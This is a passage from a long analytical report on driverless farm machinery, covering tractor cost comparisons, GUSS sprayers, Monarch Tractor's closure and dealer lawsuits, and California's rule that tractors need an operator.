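The speed limit costs more than either supervision rule because the farmer has to buy extra tractors and still plants some of the crop late. Combining the limit with one supervisor per tractor is especially expensive because every hectare takes longer and the farmer has to pay a supervisor for all of that time.

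Even where the law doesn't require supervision, the least supervision is not always the cheapest. *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* (Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2022) found that the cheapest level ranged from 13% to 85% of the machines' field time, depending on how often the robots needed help, where the supervisor was and how many robots were working. If a robot stops often, a supervisor in the field may save the farm more than they cost by restarting it quickly.

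### One large tractor or two small ones

This example compares a large tractor and driver with two small driverless tractors for planting 1,000 hectares a year. The small machines are priced at what Miller reports for Pottinger's tractor and planter. Those were several years old, so the large machines are priced about 30% below the Indiana study's list prices for new machines.

The example assumes a wage of $30 an hour and an annual equipment cost of 15% of the purchase price. It counts the full cost of the planters but only half the cost of the tractors, because the tractors also do other work. It also assumes that turns and stops take 30% of the time, that each small tractor needs a supervisor for 10% of its working time, and that fuel costs are the same.

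| | One large tractor with a driver | Two small driverless tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Price of tractors and kits | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| Price of planters | $190,000 | $180,000 |
| Width of each planter | 12 m | 6 m |
| Speed | 8 km/h | 4.8 km/h |
| Working hours a day | 12 | 18 |
| Days to plant 1,000 hectares | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Equipment cost per hectare | $57.00 | $55.50 |
| Labour cost per hectare | $4.46 | $1.49 |
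| Total cost per hectare | $61.46 | $56.99 |

The small tractors are cheaper by about $4.50 a hectare. They need much more machine time, however, so every additional minute of supervision per hour adds up. The share of machine time at which their advantage disappears is:

s = (equipment saving + driver's cost) / (wage × machine hours per hectare)

s = (1.50 + 4.46) / (30 × 0.496) = 0.40

The two tractors therefore break even with the large one if each needs 24 minutes of supervision per hour of work (40% of the time), or 48 minutes for the pair. If Pottinger's four daily checks took half an hour each, they would use about 11% of an 18-hour day, not counting refills, corners and alerts. If one person watched both tractors constantly, the pair would cost slightly more than the large tractor. At 2 miles (3.2 kilometres) an hour, the break-even share falls from 40% to 27%, and planting takes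 nearly 21 days.

The price of the machines matters even more. The small tractors would be cheaper than a new large tractor and planter at full list price, even with a full-time supervisor for each small tractor. But if the large tractor and planter cost $375,000, half of what Pottinger's two old sets were reportedly worth, they would be cheaper even if the small tractors needed no supervision. A fee of four dollars an acre would also eliminate the small tractors' advantage.

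Pottinger bought one small tractor rather than two. Using one in the example would halve the equipment cost to about $28 a hectare, but planting 1,000 hectares would take almost four weeks of 18-hour days, and a wet spring may not have that many days suitable for planting.

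## Two California machines compared: GUSS orchard sprayers and Monarch tractors

Two Californian companies founded in 2018 tried to remove the need for a driver in orchard and vineyard work. GUSS Automation, in the Central Valley town of Kingsburg, built a machine that only sprays. Monarch Tractor, in Livermore near San Francisco, built the MK-V, an electric tractor for almost any job on a small farm, with or without a driver. John Deere now owns GUSS, which still sells sprayers. Monarch closed in April 2026, while three of its dealers were suing it.

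### How the sprayer follows a row

When Dave Crinklaw founded GUSS, he had been running a commercial spraying business since 1982, and he designed the machine to address that business's problems. An orchard sprayer is a tank with a large fan that blows a mist of pesticide into the trees on both sides. It drives down a row at a steady speed, turns into the next row and stops when the tank is empty.

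Setting up a GUSS sprayer takes three steps, according to GUSS (2026). First, the grower draws a map of the orchard, usually in the office, and checks it on the ground. The map lasts for the life of the orchard because the trees don't move. Next, the grower chooses the nozzles, speed, pump pressure, flow rate and number of rows per refill. The last step is to assign each sprayer a route.

Speed and flow have to match, or the trees get the wrong dose. The standard formula is:

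flow (gallons per minute) = dose (gallons per acre) × speed (mph) × row spacing (feet) / 495

To apply 100 gallons an acre in rows 20 feet apart, a sprayer moving at 2.1 miles (3.4 kilometres) an hour must release about 8.5 gallons a minute. At half that speed and the same flow, the trees would get twice the dose.

The GUSS sprayer navigates by satellite positioning, lidar and other sensors. GUSS does not explain how its software combines them, but satellite positioning can identify the row, and lidar can measure the distance to the trees on either side when leaves block the satellite signal. The standard model is 8 feet 3 inches wide, which leaves just under 6 feet (1.8 metres) between each side and the trunks in a 20-foot row. A heading error of one degree would take the sprayer into the trunks in about 100 metres, so it has to keep correcting its course.

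GUSS has since adapted the design to similar jobs. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Buys GUSS Automation Platform* (2025) describes a version that detects weeds and sprays only the weeds, and a smaller one for vineyards, berries and closely planted orchards.

### One person and eight sprayers

The supervisor in the pickup truck may watch up to eight sprayers at once, seeing each one's position, speed and spray rate on a laptop and hearing an alert when a machine detects a problem. Deere called the machines "semi-autonomous" in *Joint Venture* (2022) and now describes their operation as supervised autonomy.

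In GUSS's example of a large farm, eight driverless sprayers and three workers take the place of 15 workers and 12 tractors with sprayers. The three workers are presumably a supervisor and two drivers of nurse trucks, which bring fresh spray mix to the field. The example assumes that each driverless sprayer does the work of one and a half ordinary ones because it takes no breaks and spends less time refilling. Both the example and the claim that most buyers recover their money in one to three years come from the manufacturer.

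On a small farm, one worker can do the whole job, driving to the pump, mixing the next load and bringing it back while the sprayer works. GUSS says this cuts the time lost at each refill from 45 minutes to three. Most of that gain comes from bringing the mix to the sprayer. An ordinary tractor could be refilled the same way, but the farm would then need a second worker.

This arrangement also means the supervisor may be driving or handling chemicals when an alert sounds, and is even less likely to notice a person the sprayer has failed to detect.

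People regularly work close to the sprayers to refill them. At 100 gallons an acre, the 600-gallon tank covers six acres, which takes a little over an hour. Eight sprayers would therefore need about 80 refills in a 12-hour shift, and each refill requires somebody to work beside a machine that weighs more than 5 tonnes empty.

### Why the orchard should be empty anyway

Growers must keep people away from spraying whether or not the sprayer has a driver, because the mist can poison them. Federal rules generally require whoever is applying the pesticide to stop if an unprotected person comes within 100 feet (30 metres) of this type of sprayer. Workers must usually stay out of the sprayed area for hours or days afterwards.

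The clearest safety benefit is therefore to the driver, who no longer spends the shift next to the mist. John Deere (2024) also says the machine pauses spraying when people are close. That limits a bystander's exposure to the chemical, but the vehicle still has to stop before it hits them. Its low speed keeps the stopping distance short, at about 70 centimetres from 2.1 miles an hour, with the delay and braking assumed earlier for the ISO 18497 table.

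It is less clear how GUSS sprayers comply with California's rule that a tractor needs an operator. *Calif.’s ongoing ban of autonomous tractors a major setback* (Oitzman, 2022) treats the rule as a ban. A supervisor in a pickup is not at the controls in the ordinary sense, and neither GUSS's brochure nor Deere's announcement that it had bought the company explains how this arrangement satisfies the rule.

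### What the sprayers' record contains

According to the most recent totals, from John Deere (2025), more than 250 GUSS machines had sprayed 2.6 million acres (about 1.05 million hectares) in 500,000 autonomous hours by August 2025. The acreage presumably counts an orchard again each time a machine sprays it.

These totals work out to 5.2 acres an hour, or an average speed of about 2.1 miles an hour in 20-foot rows, which is a plausible pace for spraying. Each machine has worked an average of 2,000 hours without a driver, so growers are using the sprayers for routine work and not just for demonstrations.

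The totals are much less informative about safety, because Deere gives no count of collisions, false stops or close calls. There appears to be no public report of a GUSS sprayer injuring anyone, but clipping a tree or stopping just short of a worker would not normally make the news. Like Thorvald, the sprayers have also worked mostly where there were few people to detect.

### A tractor for every job

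Monarch's founders wanted one machine that small farms could use for many jobs. iFixit, a repair website, lists mowing, tilling, weeding under the vines and pushing feed to cattle among the MK-V's intended uses. The tractor had a standard hitch and power take-off, so it could work with ordinary implements.

The Monarch tractor had two 3D cameras and six ordinary ones. According to NVIDIA's *Cheers to AI*, it could send an alert when an unidentified object blocked its path and stop spraying if it detected a person. NVIDIA supplied the tractor's computers and was promoting them.

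Some of the marketing claimed far more autonomy than farmers were using. MathWorks' *Autonomous Electric Tractor Brings Artificial Intelligence to the Field*, another supplier's promotion, credits the tractor at Wente Vineyards in Livermore with "complete autonomy". But Monarch Tractor's *Self-driving Tractors Could Be Widespread on California Farms by Next Year* reports that Wente, which had been testing the tractors since 2019, had so far kept drivers aboard.

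A general-purpose tractor is harder to automate than an orchard sprayer because each job creates a different problem. A mower can pass half a metre from a vine, but a weeding blade has to work right beside the trunk without cutting it. In a dairy, the tractor has to allow for cattle and workers on foot. A developer who solves one of these problems still has to test the others separately, whereas GUSS could concentrate on spraying.

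Monarch's most successful driverless job was also a narrow one, pushing feed back within reach of dairy cows. Cows scatter their feed as they eat, so this has to be done several times a day. In 2025 Monarch began selling a version of the MK-V that did it without a driver in outdoor dairy lanes, according to Precision Farming Dealer. The tractor repeats a short, familiar route, much as a GUSS sprayer does.

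The Monarch tractor did less well in vineyards, at least for Patrick O'Connor, a Californian winemaker who tested it for three years. In Farm Equipment's *Monarch Tractor Shuts the Doors*, he recalls that it hit his vines when following a row by itself and was "never to a point where you could be driverless". Walter Duflock of Western Growers, a farmers' association, said he had heard that the tractors bumped into things and stopped too slowly. Western Growers' *The agtech cost of overpromising* also repeats second-hand reports of collisions.

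Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, maintains that the technology worked. In AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*, he cites more than 500 machines and more than 130,000 hours of customer use. The table compares these figures with Deere's for GUSS.

| | GUSS sprayers | Monarch MK-V |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Spraying trees, vines and weeds | Mowing, tilling, weeding, feed pushing and other jobs |
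| Power | Mostly diesel | Battery |
| Machines | More than 250 | More than 500 |
| Hours | 500,000 autonomous | More than 130,000, apparently with and without a driver |
| Average hours per machine | About 2,000 | About 260 |

GUSS had more time to build up hours because Monarch delivered many of its tractors in its last few years, but 260 hours is still only about six and a half weeks of full-time work. Penmetsa does not specify how many of Monarch's hours were driverless, so the total is very weak evidence of how much the tractors operated autonomously.

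### What three dealers allege

The dealers' lawsuits depend on the answer to that question. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealership, bought ten MK-Vs in 2024 to resell. It paid more than $770,000, or about $77,000 each, according to the Miami Herald's *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry*. Burks alleges that Monarch described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time", and that they could not work autonomously when they arrived.

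Burks's complaint also contains the most specific allegation in the three cases. According to Pleasanton Weekly, Burks claims that Monarch's sales team tried several times to make the tractors work, then admitted "both verbally and in writing" that the tractors had limited autonomy and could not operate autonomously indoors. Burks should be able to produce the written admission if it exists.

Two dealers in Washington state sued Monarch in December 2025. Farmers Equipment Company alleges that the tractors "did not perform as represented" (Adlin, 2025, *Monarch Overhyped 'Driver-Optional' Tractors, Ex-Dealer Says*). Burrows Tractor, which became Monarch's first dealer in October 2023, alleges that more than two years later the tractors still could not work autonomously as promised. All three dealers also complain of poor support and say that Monarch would not take the tractors back.

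Monarch's lawyers denied the allegations in all three cases. Early in 2026 they asked to withdraw because the company had stopped instructing and paying them, and the courts agreed. The dealers then appear to have taken steps to combine their cases in Idaho, where the deadlines were 10 July 2026 for mediation and 25 September for motions.

No judgment or settlement appears to be public in the Burks, Burrows or Farmers Equipment case, so the claims remain allegations. A company generally cannot defend itself in federal court without a lawyer. Unless Monarch has hired new lawyers, the dealers could win by default, and the court might never examine whether the tractors worked.

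Monarch's own announcements lend some support to the dealers' claims. When the company raised $133 million in July 2024, it said the money would help pay for "the development of Autodrive", its system for autonomous operation. Burks had begun buying tractors earlier that year. The driverless feed pushing that Monarch launched in 2025 was for outdoor lanes, which fits the alleged admission about working indoors. The announcements suggest that the tractors the dealers bought had limited autonomy, though they don't show what Monarch told the dealers.

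### From record funding to closure

Monarch's $133 million funding round was the largest in the history of farm robotics, and the company cut 15% of its staff in the same month. It dismissed about 35 more people that November. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics company that built the tractors in Ohio, sold the factory in August 2025, which ended production there.

Monarch then tried to license its software to other manufacturers. On 19 November 2025 it sent 102 employees a letter warning of layoffs. Farm Equipment reports that its sister publication reviewed the letter. Monarch auctioned equipment from its development site in February 2026 and left its headquarters on 3 April.

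Later that month, Monarch announced that "a large global equipment manufacturer" had bought its core technology, including the software that interprets the camera images. Thorpe, in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*, reports that Bloomberg, citing two unnamed people, identified the buyer as Caterpillar. Thorpe adds that neither company had announced the deal.

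The sale shows that the technology had some value to another manufacturer, but not that the MK-V could work alone in a vineyard. The buyer also got the electric drive system and may want the software for construction machines.

### Which explanations fit

Penmetsa mainly blames the business model. He argues that Monarch should have switched from making tractors to licensing much sooner, and that American tariffs on batteries, electronics and other parts made the tractors unprofitable in 2025. He also says that in 2023 investors became less willing to fund a company that made its own machines.

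Monarch ran out of money despite raising more than $240 million. It put just over 500 machines into use, so it had raised nearly $480,000 for each one. Its record funding round came a year after the change in investors' attitudes that Penmetsa describes. The tariffs came later still, after three rounds of layoffs in 2024, so they may have hastened the end but cannot explain why the company was already shrinking.

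Immature autonomy explains more, as Penmetsa partly concedes. He told AgFunderNews that each type of farm had its own operating domain, that each "required a huge amount of effort to automate", and that he wished Monarch had concentrated on one at a time. Even dairies differed from one another, and vineyards varied in the standards they expected. Customers who had paid for a driver-optional tractor therefore had to wait while Monarch worked through these differences and kept paying its engineers and support staff.

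The tractor's battery was another handicap. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Monarch Deploys First Tractors* (2021) reported that the tractor, then priced at $50,000, could do heavy work for four to five hours and then needed up to five hours to recharge. It could therefore work at most about half the time, unless the farmer bought a spare battery for $15,000. A GUSS sprayer runs for 13 to 14 hours on a tank of diesel. Duflock, who has a ranch in Monterey County, said that many California farms have little or no charging equipment and cannot spare a tractor during busy periods.

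Penmetsa replies that an electric tractor saves $7 to $12 an hour in operating costs, enough to justify it without autonomy. But at the average of 260 hours, each machine would have saved only about $1,800 to $3,100 so far. A farmer who used one for 1,000 hours a year could save $7,000 to $12,000 in that time, so the argument is much stronger for a busy dairy than for a small vineyard.

Other companies still see a market for electric tractors. *All-electric Moonrider 27 tractor makes its Farm Progress Show debut* (Daily, 2026) reports that GoSun showed a new electric tractor at an American farm show in September 2026. *More driverless tech for Amos Power's 85hp electric tractor* (Hill, 2026) describes an American company that hopes to sell a driverless electric tractor on tracks. Manufacturers expect farmers to buy these machines, but farmers may not. Still, weak demand for electric tractors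 doesn't explain why Monarch's autonomy disappointed the people who bought its tractors.

Regulation is the least convincing explanation for Monarch's collapse as a whole. California's operator rule did make driverless work harder to sell in the company's home state. Monarch petitioned to change the rule and tested tractors under an experimental variance, a temporary permission to depart from it. But the dealers who sued were in Idaho and Washington, where the rule does not apply, and they allege that the tractors did not work. GUSS also built its business in California. In his interview with AgFunderNews, Penmetsa does not list the rule among the reasons Monarch failed.

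An unnamed industry insider told Farm Equipment's sister publication that Monarch had delayed necessary changes in strategy and that its founders knew too little about farming. Crinklaw, by contrast, had decades of experience in spraying, which fits that view. But GUSS also chose an easier problem and had Deere as a partner from 2022, so knowing the customers better does not fully explain its success.

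### Who pays when the maker disappears

Dealers risked large losses because they had bought the tractors before finding customers. Burks had also borrowed to buy its tractors, so it had to pay interest on machines it considered unsaleable.

American dealer laws are meant to limit this risk. Brett Davis, who heads a North American dealers' association, explains in Farm Equipment that a manufacturer must buy back qualifying new stock when its relationship with a dealer ends. This protection is worth little if the manufacturer has no money. Davis represents dealers, but the withdrawal of Monarch's unpaid lawyers supports that concern, since a company that cannot pay its lawyers may not be able to buy back tractors either. A dealer could reduce the risk by taking a few tractors on consignment, paying only for those it sells, or by asking for a bank guarantee.

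Farmers who had bought Monarch tractors lost support from the company. Penmetsa acknowledged that Monarch found it hard to support some customers after it changed strategy. According to Pleasanton Weekly, by March 2026 emails to the company's media addresses were bouncing and its listed phone number played an advertisement for a medical alarm. In its closing statement, Monarch thanked its customers but did not say who, if anyone, would repair their tractors or update the software.

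A driverless tractor depends on its maker more than an ordinary one does. An independent mechanic can usually repair a hydraulic leak, but not a fault in the software that detects people. Monarch also monitored its tractors remotely and alerted farmers when dirt was blocking a camera. If nobody maintains that service, an owner who keeps using the autonomous features may not know when a camera is blocked.

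The MK-V has a driver's seat, so an owner can keep using it as an ordinary electric tractor until something important breaks. O'Connor uses his only to store electricity and cut wood. A GUSS sprayer has no driver's seat, so its owner depends even more on the company that maintains its software. Deere has kept the Kingsburg factory and services the sprayers through its dealers, which makes a sudden loss of support much less likely.

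## California's rule that every tractor needs an operator

California requires every self-propelled farm machine to have an operator at its controls whenever it moves under its own power. The rule, section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety regulations, dates from the 1970s. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes these regulations, has twice refused to change it, mainly because there was little evidence on how safely driverless machines work around people. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces the regulations, accepts driverless machines in fields without workers.

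### What the rule requires

Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, gives the rule's full text. The operator must be "stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may be outside the cab, but must be on the machine and within reach of controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping.

One exception lets the operator of a machine steered by a furrow between the crop rows walk alongside it. The operator must have a good view of the machine's path and of any workers nearby, have the controls within easy reach, stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of them, and keep the machine to 2 miles (3.2 kilometres) an hour. These conditions are stricter than the 2 mph limit alone, which Shockley and colleagues tested in their model of a Kentucky farm. They are closer to the model's most expensive case, which combined that limit with one supervisor for each tractor.

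The rule dates from 1977, according to Rice Farming. Agri-Pulse reports that it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured field workers. A driverless machine removes both dangers, but people on the ground, who in the 1970s depended on the driver to notice them, are still at risk.

Monarch Tractor later suggested that a tractor's sensors and software might count as its operator. Kernazitskas, an engineer on the board's staff, thought the rule implied a person but did not specify whether someone watching on a laptop would qualify. Cal/OSHA considered the wording clear, and the board agreed.

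### Two petitions

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a trade group, filed the first petition in November 2018. It wanted to let operators work away from an autonomous machine as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions, which would have left manufacturers to decide what was safe. The group also said the machines would need to work close to people.

Cal/OSHA staff visited two sites and consulted experts, but found very little data on safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied the petition in May 2019. Its *Petition File No. 571 Decision* (2019) lists questions that still needed discussion, including how to keep workers away from a machine working alone and whether injuries should have their own reporting procedure.

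Monarch's petition of December 2021 was more detailed, and Vegetable Growers News (2022) reports that 30 farm and equipment organisations supported it. Monarch proposed that manufacturers test their technology in two stages before anyone used it without a driver. The first would last up to 500 hours or one year, with an operator on the tractor. The second would add 500 hours across all four seasons, with a remote operator on site and nobody on the tractor. Any accident or close call would keep the technology from advancing to the next stage.

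These conditions are less strict than they sound, because a tractor that averaged one close call every 1,000 hours would still have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 hours without one. They would also give a manufacturer a strong reason not to record close calls, since a single one could stop its progress.

Cal/OSHA recommended denial because it had too little data to conclude that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board's staff recommended setting up an advisory committee. On 16 June 2022 the board denied the petition by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

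Several board members objected that Monarch was testing its tractors on farms without union representation. David Harrison, a board member and construction union official, argues in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* that immigrant workers on such farms are the least likely to report a serious hazard. This affects the evidence as well as fairness, because a close call that the tractor's sensors miss will be recorded only if someone reports it.

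Members who supported the petition replied that the technology would spread whether or not the board studied it. One of them, Nola Kennedy, a professor of occupational health, pointed out that other manufacturers and states had data too.

### What Monarch's trial produced

Monarch already had its experimental variance when it filed the petition. Cal/OSHA had approved the variance on 6 August 2021, after two years of planning, for up to five years at two sites. Monarch Tractor's *Overcoming misconceptions about future of autonomous farming in California* identifies the sites as the Wente and Crocker & Starr vineyards. A union appealed against the variance, and the dispute ended in a settlement.

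The tractor's response depended on how close a worker was:

| Distance from the tractor | Response |
|---|---|
| 16 to 33 feet (5 to 10 metres) | Sound and light warnings |
| 7 to 16 feet (2 to 5 metres) | Slow down |
| Less than 7 feet (2 metres) | Stop |

Monarch's petition would have required the tractor to stop fully before anyone came within 7 feet. That is safer than the design used in the trial, which Kernazitskas describes as starting to stop at 7 feet. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for the ISO 18497 table, a tractor that starts to stop when someone walking towards it is 7 feet away can avoid hitting them only if it is moving at about 2 miles an hour or less. The safety of the trial design therefore depended heavily on how much the tractor had already slowed by that point.

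Monarch said that by June 2022 the tractors had worked more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call. Even if the company had recorded every event, the underlying rate could still be fairly high. A tractor that averaged one close call every 430 hours would have about a 5% chance of going 1,300 hours without one.

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA concluded that the trial had produced no data on safety around workers, because no workers had been in the fields. This is hard to reconcile with what Kernazitskas wrote two years earlier, that Monarch had provided data showing its driverless tractors detecting workers "thousands of times each month".

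One possible explanation is that the tractors were detecting the people running the trial. Detections can also far outnumber encounters. If software counts every image, a supervisor in view for five minutes at three images a second adds 900 detections. Harrison told the board in November 2024 that the trial's data was inaccurate for many reasons, which he did not list.

The trial was also poorly designed for answering the main question. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, criticised it in 2022 for allowing only two sites and having no clear criteria for moving to wider use. He expected some kinds of accident to appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions.

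### Why an empty field is outside the rule

Cal/OSHA also explained in its August 2024 memo when the rule applies. Its authority covers workplaces, so it does not treat a field as a worksite when no employees are there. This means a farmer may run a driverless machine in an empty field without a variance. Rice Farming reports that this allowed driverless orchard sprayers, which helps explain how GUSS can operate in California.

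Workers still have to approach a GUSS sprayer to refill it. The rule applies only to machines "in motion", so a worker can presumably fill the tank while the sprayer is stopped, as long as it does not move until the worker is out of danger.

The required distance is less clear. Agri-Pulse describes the test as whether any worker is in the machine's "zone of danger", which could be much smaller than the field. The law firm Haynes Boone uses the same phrase in *Cal-OSHA Regulatory Landscape* and advises farms to assess whether workers would be inside the zone. Neither gives a distance. A safe distance would depend on the machine's speed and width, as the stopping calculations for ISO 18497 showed.

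When a driverless tractor works in an empty field, people also have to be kept out. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which represents farmworkers' interests, argued that Cal/OSHA could still act against employers who had no policy for keeping workers out. She wanted immediate guidance on notices, training and signs. But even a good policy for employees might not keep out a neighbour or the farmer's child, whose presence alone would not make the field a workplace.

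This reading suits tillage, spraying and Thorvald's night-time ultraviolet treatment, but it is little help for jobs such as carrying boxes for grape pickers, where the machine is useful only if people are nearby.

### The advisory committee

For machines that work near people, Cal/OSHA's memo proposed starting with robots that weigh less than 500 pounds (227 kilograms), have less than 20 horsepower and travel at less than 2 miles an hour. Thorvald, at about 900 pounds, would be too heavy. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* notes that many ride-on lawnmowers would exceed the limits too.

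The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board discussed the memo on 21 November 2024 (transcript in *Public Meeting, Public Hearing, and Business Meeting*, 2024). The chair, Joseph Alioto, thought the limits would exclude most of the machines that farms use. Harrison preferred to keep the limits until better data was available. Kennedy suggested limiting the type of work instead, beginning with spraying and tillage. The board directed its staff to set up an advisory committee, with no size limit on the machines it could discuss.

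The committee met three times in 2025, including a field demonstration in Salinas. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting Invited Member Roster* (2025) lists 25 organisations for the May meeting. Four were machinery companies or their trade group, four represented growers, and eight were unions or worker advocates, including the Teamsters and the United Farm Workers Foundation. The rest were government agencies and universities. Workers' organisations had as many seats as growers and machinery makers combined, which answered one of the main complaints about Monarch's trial.

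### Why injury records miss these machines

The committee found very few figures on injuries caused by autonomous tractors, in California or elsewhere. Agri-Pulse attributes this largely to accident reporting systems that do not distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones.

Shutske told the committee in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that American data systems had only recently changed to identify farm robots and autonomous machines. Older records are therefore a poor source on injuries involving these machines, and finding none in them would not show that none had happened.

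Less serious incidents are even easier to miss. The reports of Monarch tractors hitting vines came from a customer's interview and second-hand accounts, not from an official database. They also don't show how often such collisions happened, because nobody counted the hours the tractors worked without a driver.

Shutske wants manufacturers to keep records of their machines' encounters, covering successful stops as well as close calls, and to note the conditions at the time. Manufacturers would pool these records anonymously, grouped by job and type of sensor. For example, one group might cover tractors that use lidar while tilling.

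Successful stops matter because they show how often a machine needed its safety system. Ten close calls would be alarming if the machine had encountered people only 20 times, but much less so if it had encountered them 20,000 times. Pooling data across companies would help identify difficult conditions, such as low sun, sooner than one company could alone. Pooled data would be less useful for judging a particular tractor, because two machines with the same lidar may use very different software.

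Emily Bryson of California's pesticide regulator told the committee that state agencies could not process so many records, and that the data might be out of date by the time they received it. Yancy Yap, a Cal/OSHA engineer, raised the problem of machines that combine sensors from several suppliers, where each sensor may pass its own test but the combination may still miss people.

### Four options

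The board's staff presented four options in late 2025, as Agri-Pulse reports:

| Option | What it would allow or require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, low-powered, slow machines could work in fields with people | Most farm machines would not qualify |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer during tests, as in California's staged approach to driverless cars | Makers would pay for a person during every test |
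| Approval before sale | Cal/OSHA would review each machine, and users would promptly report accidents and near misses | The agency could face a long backlog |
| No new rule for now | Companies could still apply for variances | Each application takes a lot of time |

Requiring approval would give Cal/OSHA the most control. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers warned that hundreds of applications could overwhelm the agency. Software updates would add to the work, because an update can change how well a machine detects people. The agency would have to decide which updates needed a new review.

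Supervised testing would be quicker to start, but an observer beside the field might not be able to stop a tractor in time. A safety driver could brake at once, but a machine without a cab has nowhere for a driver to sit.

Several industry representatives preferred no new rule for now and better use of existing permissions, such as variances. Monarch's variance, however, took two years to plan, and Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said that start-ups typically raise money on 18-month timelines. A company that waited as long as Monarch could run out of money before its trial began.

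### The case for changing the rule, and the case against

Growers' best safety argument is for automating jobs that endanger the driver. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower on California's Central Coast, told the board that with autonomous sprayers, people don't have to wear protective suits or risk exposure. He also said autonomous tractors had made his farm more productive and his employees' work easier. His experience supports using these machines, but it doesn't show how reliably they detect a worker on foot.

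Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called it absurd that the rule applies only to agriculture, when similar machines already work without riders in parks and beside roads. He has a point about consistency, since parks are full of people. But the inconsistency could justify stricter rules for parks as easily as looser ones for farms, and crews in Californian fields often work close to machines.

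Makers also point to mining. Nick Tindall of the Association of Equipment Manufacturers told the board that driverless mining trucks had covered more than 90 million miles with no reported incidents. This is an industry claim and covers only reported incidents, and access is much easier to control at a mine than on a farm. Shutske also considers mining one of the closest comparisons, but notes that its machines work in highly defined spaces. The comparison therefore supports driverless work in closed fields more strongly than driverless work among fruit pickers.

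Mitch Steiger, speaking for a teachers' union in support of farmworker advocates, wanted a person on board to take over when the technology failed. He said that several exhibitors at a California farm show couldn't demonstrate their machines because the machines weren't working. A driver can notice faults that sensors miss, but remains exposed to rollovers and pesticides. Kevin Bland, who represents construction contractors, replied that his last three fatality cases all involved people struck by equipment that had a driver. Three cases can't show whether machines are safer with or without one.

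Katten said that dust and mud can cover sensors, branches can damage them, and poor mobile coverage can interrupt remote supervision. She and Cal/OSHA's Eric Berg also worried that robots could force people to work faster. Berg said this could increase heat illness and strain injuries, which was one reason for the proposed speed limit. Better obstacle detection would not prevent this harm, because a robot's pace could injure workers even if the robot never touched them.

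Jobs are also part of the dispute. Cal-OSHA Reporter describes labour's opposition as "ostensibly" about safety and notes that automation also affects employment. Growers and manufacturers have money at stake too, so neither side's motives are evidence of whether the machines are safe. Renee Guerrero Deleon, of a workplace safety coalition in southern California, asked that workers know when an autonomous vehicle is operating and be able to report accidents without fear of retaliation. Both protections would be useful whatever either side's motives.

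### Does the rule block the evidence needed to change it?

Bland warned that restricting trials for lack of data could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Miiller made a similar argument, noting that California studies driverless cars on real streets. Without a variance, the rule prohibits the most realistic test, a driverless machine working among employees, but it leaves several other ways to gather evidence.

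The simplest way to measure missed detections and false stops in Californian vineyards is to keep an operator at the controls while the tractor drives itself. This complies with the rule, and the tractor can record every person it detects or misses while the operator is ready to brake. However, the manufacturer would have to pay the operator, and workers might behave differently because they could see someone in the seat.

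A manufacturer could also use dummies in an otherwise empty field. Testers could place them behind vines or lay them on the ground, and repeat each test in dust and low sun, without risking anyone's life as long as they stayed out of the danger zone themselves. Computer simulation can cover many more situations. However, developers decide everything that dummies and simulated people do, so these methods are good for measuring known dangers but poor at revealing ones that nobody has imagined.

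Small robots could show how real people behave near driverless machines. Berg considered them ideal because they work closely with people and are less likely to cause serious injury. They would be a weaker test of whether a tractor can detect people in time. Under the assumptions used for the ISO 18497 table, a robot moving at 2 miles an hour needs to detect someone walking towards it from about 2.2 metres away, while a tractor at 20 km/h needs nearly 16 metres. A robot could therefore detect everyone it meets in time using sensors whose range is too short for the tractor.

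Other states can supply more operating hours because the operator rule applies only in California. Agtonomy, a California company that automates tractors, often works elsewhere. Shutske told the committee that whether people trust the data matters more than where it comes from. He cited Carnegie Mellon's tests in a Florida orange grove, though researchers there had found it hard to detect people who were lying down or partly hidden. Katten objects that the machines have mostly worked in the Midwest, where farming needs far fewer people in the fields. Hours from a vegetable farm in Arizona would probably be more relevant to California than hours of tillage in Iowa.

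The rule therefore limits the collection of evidence less than its critics suggest. Makers could already measure detection in California and publish the results. They cannot easily study how workers there behave after months beside a machine with nobody on board, when they may have stopped paying attention to it. California would need a trial to study this, with workers present, independent records and protection for anyone who reports a close call.

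### Where the rule stood in 2026

After the staff presented the four options, Alioto said the board would not choose among them soon. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees*, updated in 2026, lists the tractor committee's last meeting as August 2025 and gives no date for another. At the end of August 2026, *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) still described state code as requiring a human to direct the machines. No decision by the board between September and early December appears to be public.

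Monarch's variance was due to end in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. No extension appears to be public, and one seems unlikely because the company closed in April.

Agtonomy applied for its own experimental variance in January 2025. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) describes an unnamed start-up in South San Francisco, almost certainly Agtonomy, that was still seeking approval in June. The outcome does not appear to be public. An approved trial would produce the missing evidence only if people were working in the fields.

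## The European Machinery Regulation and the British and Australian codes

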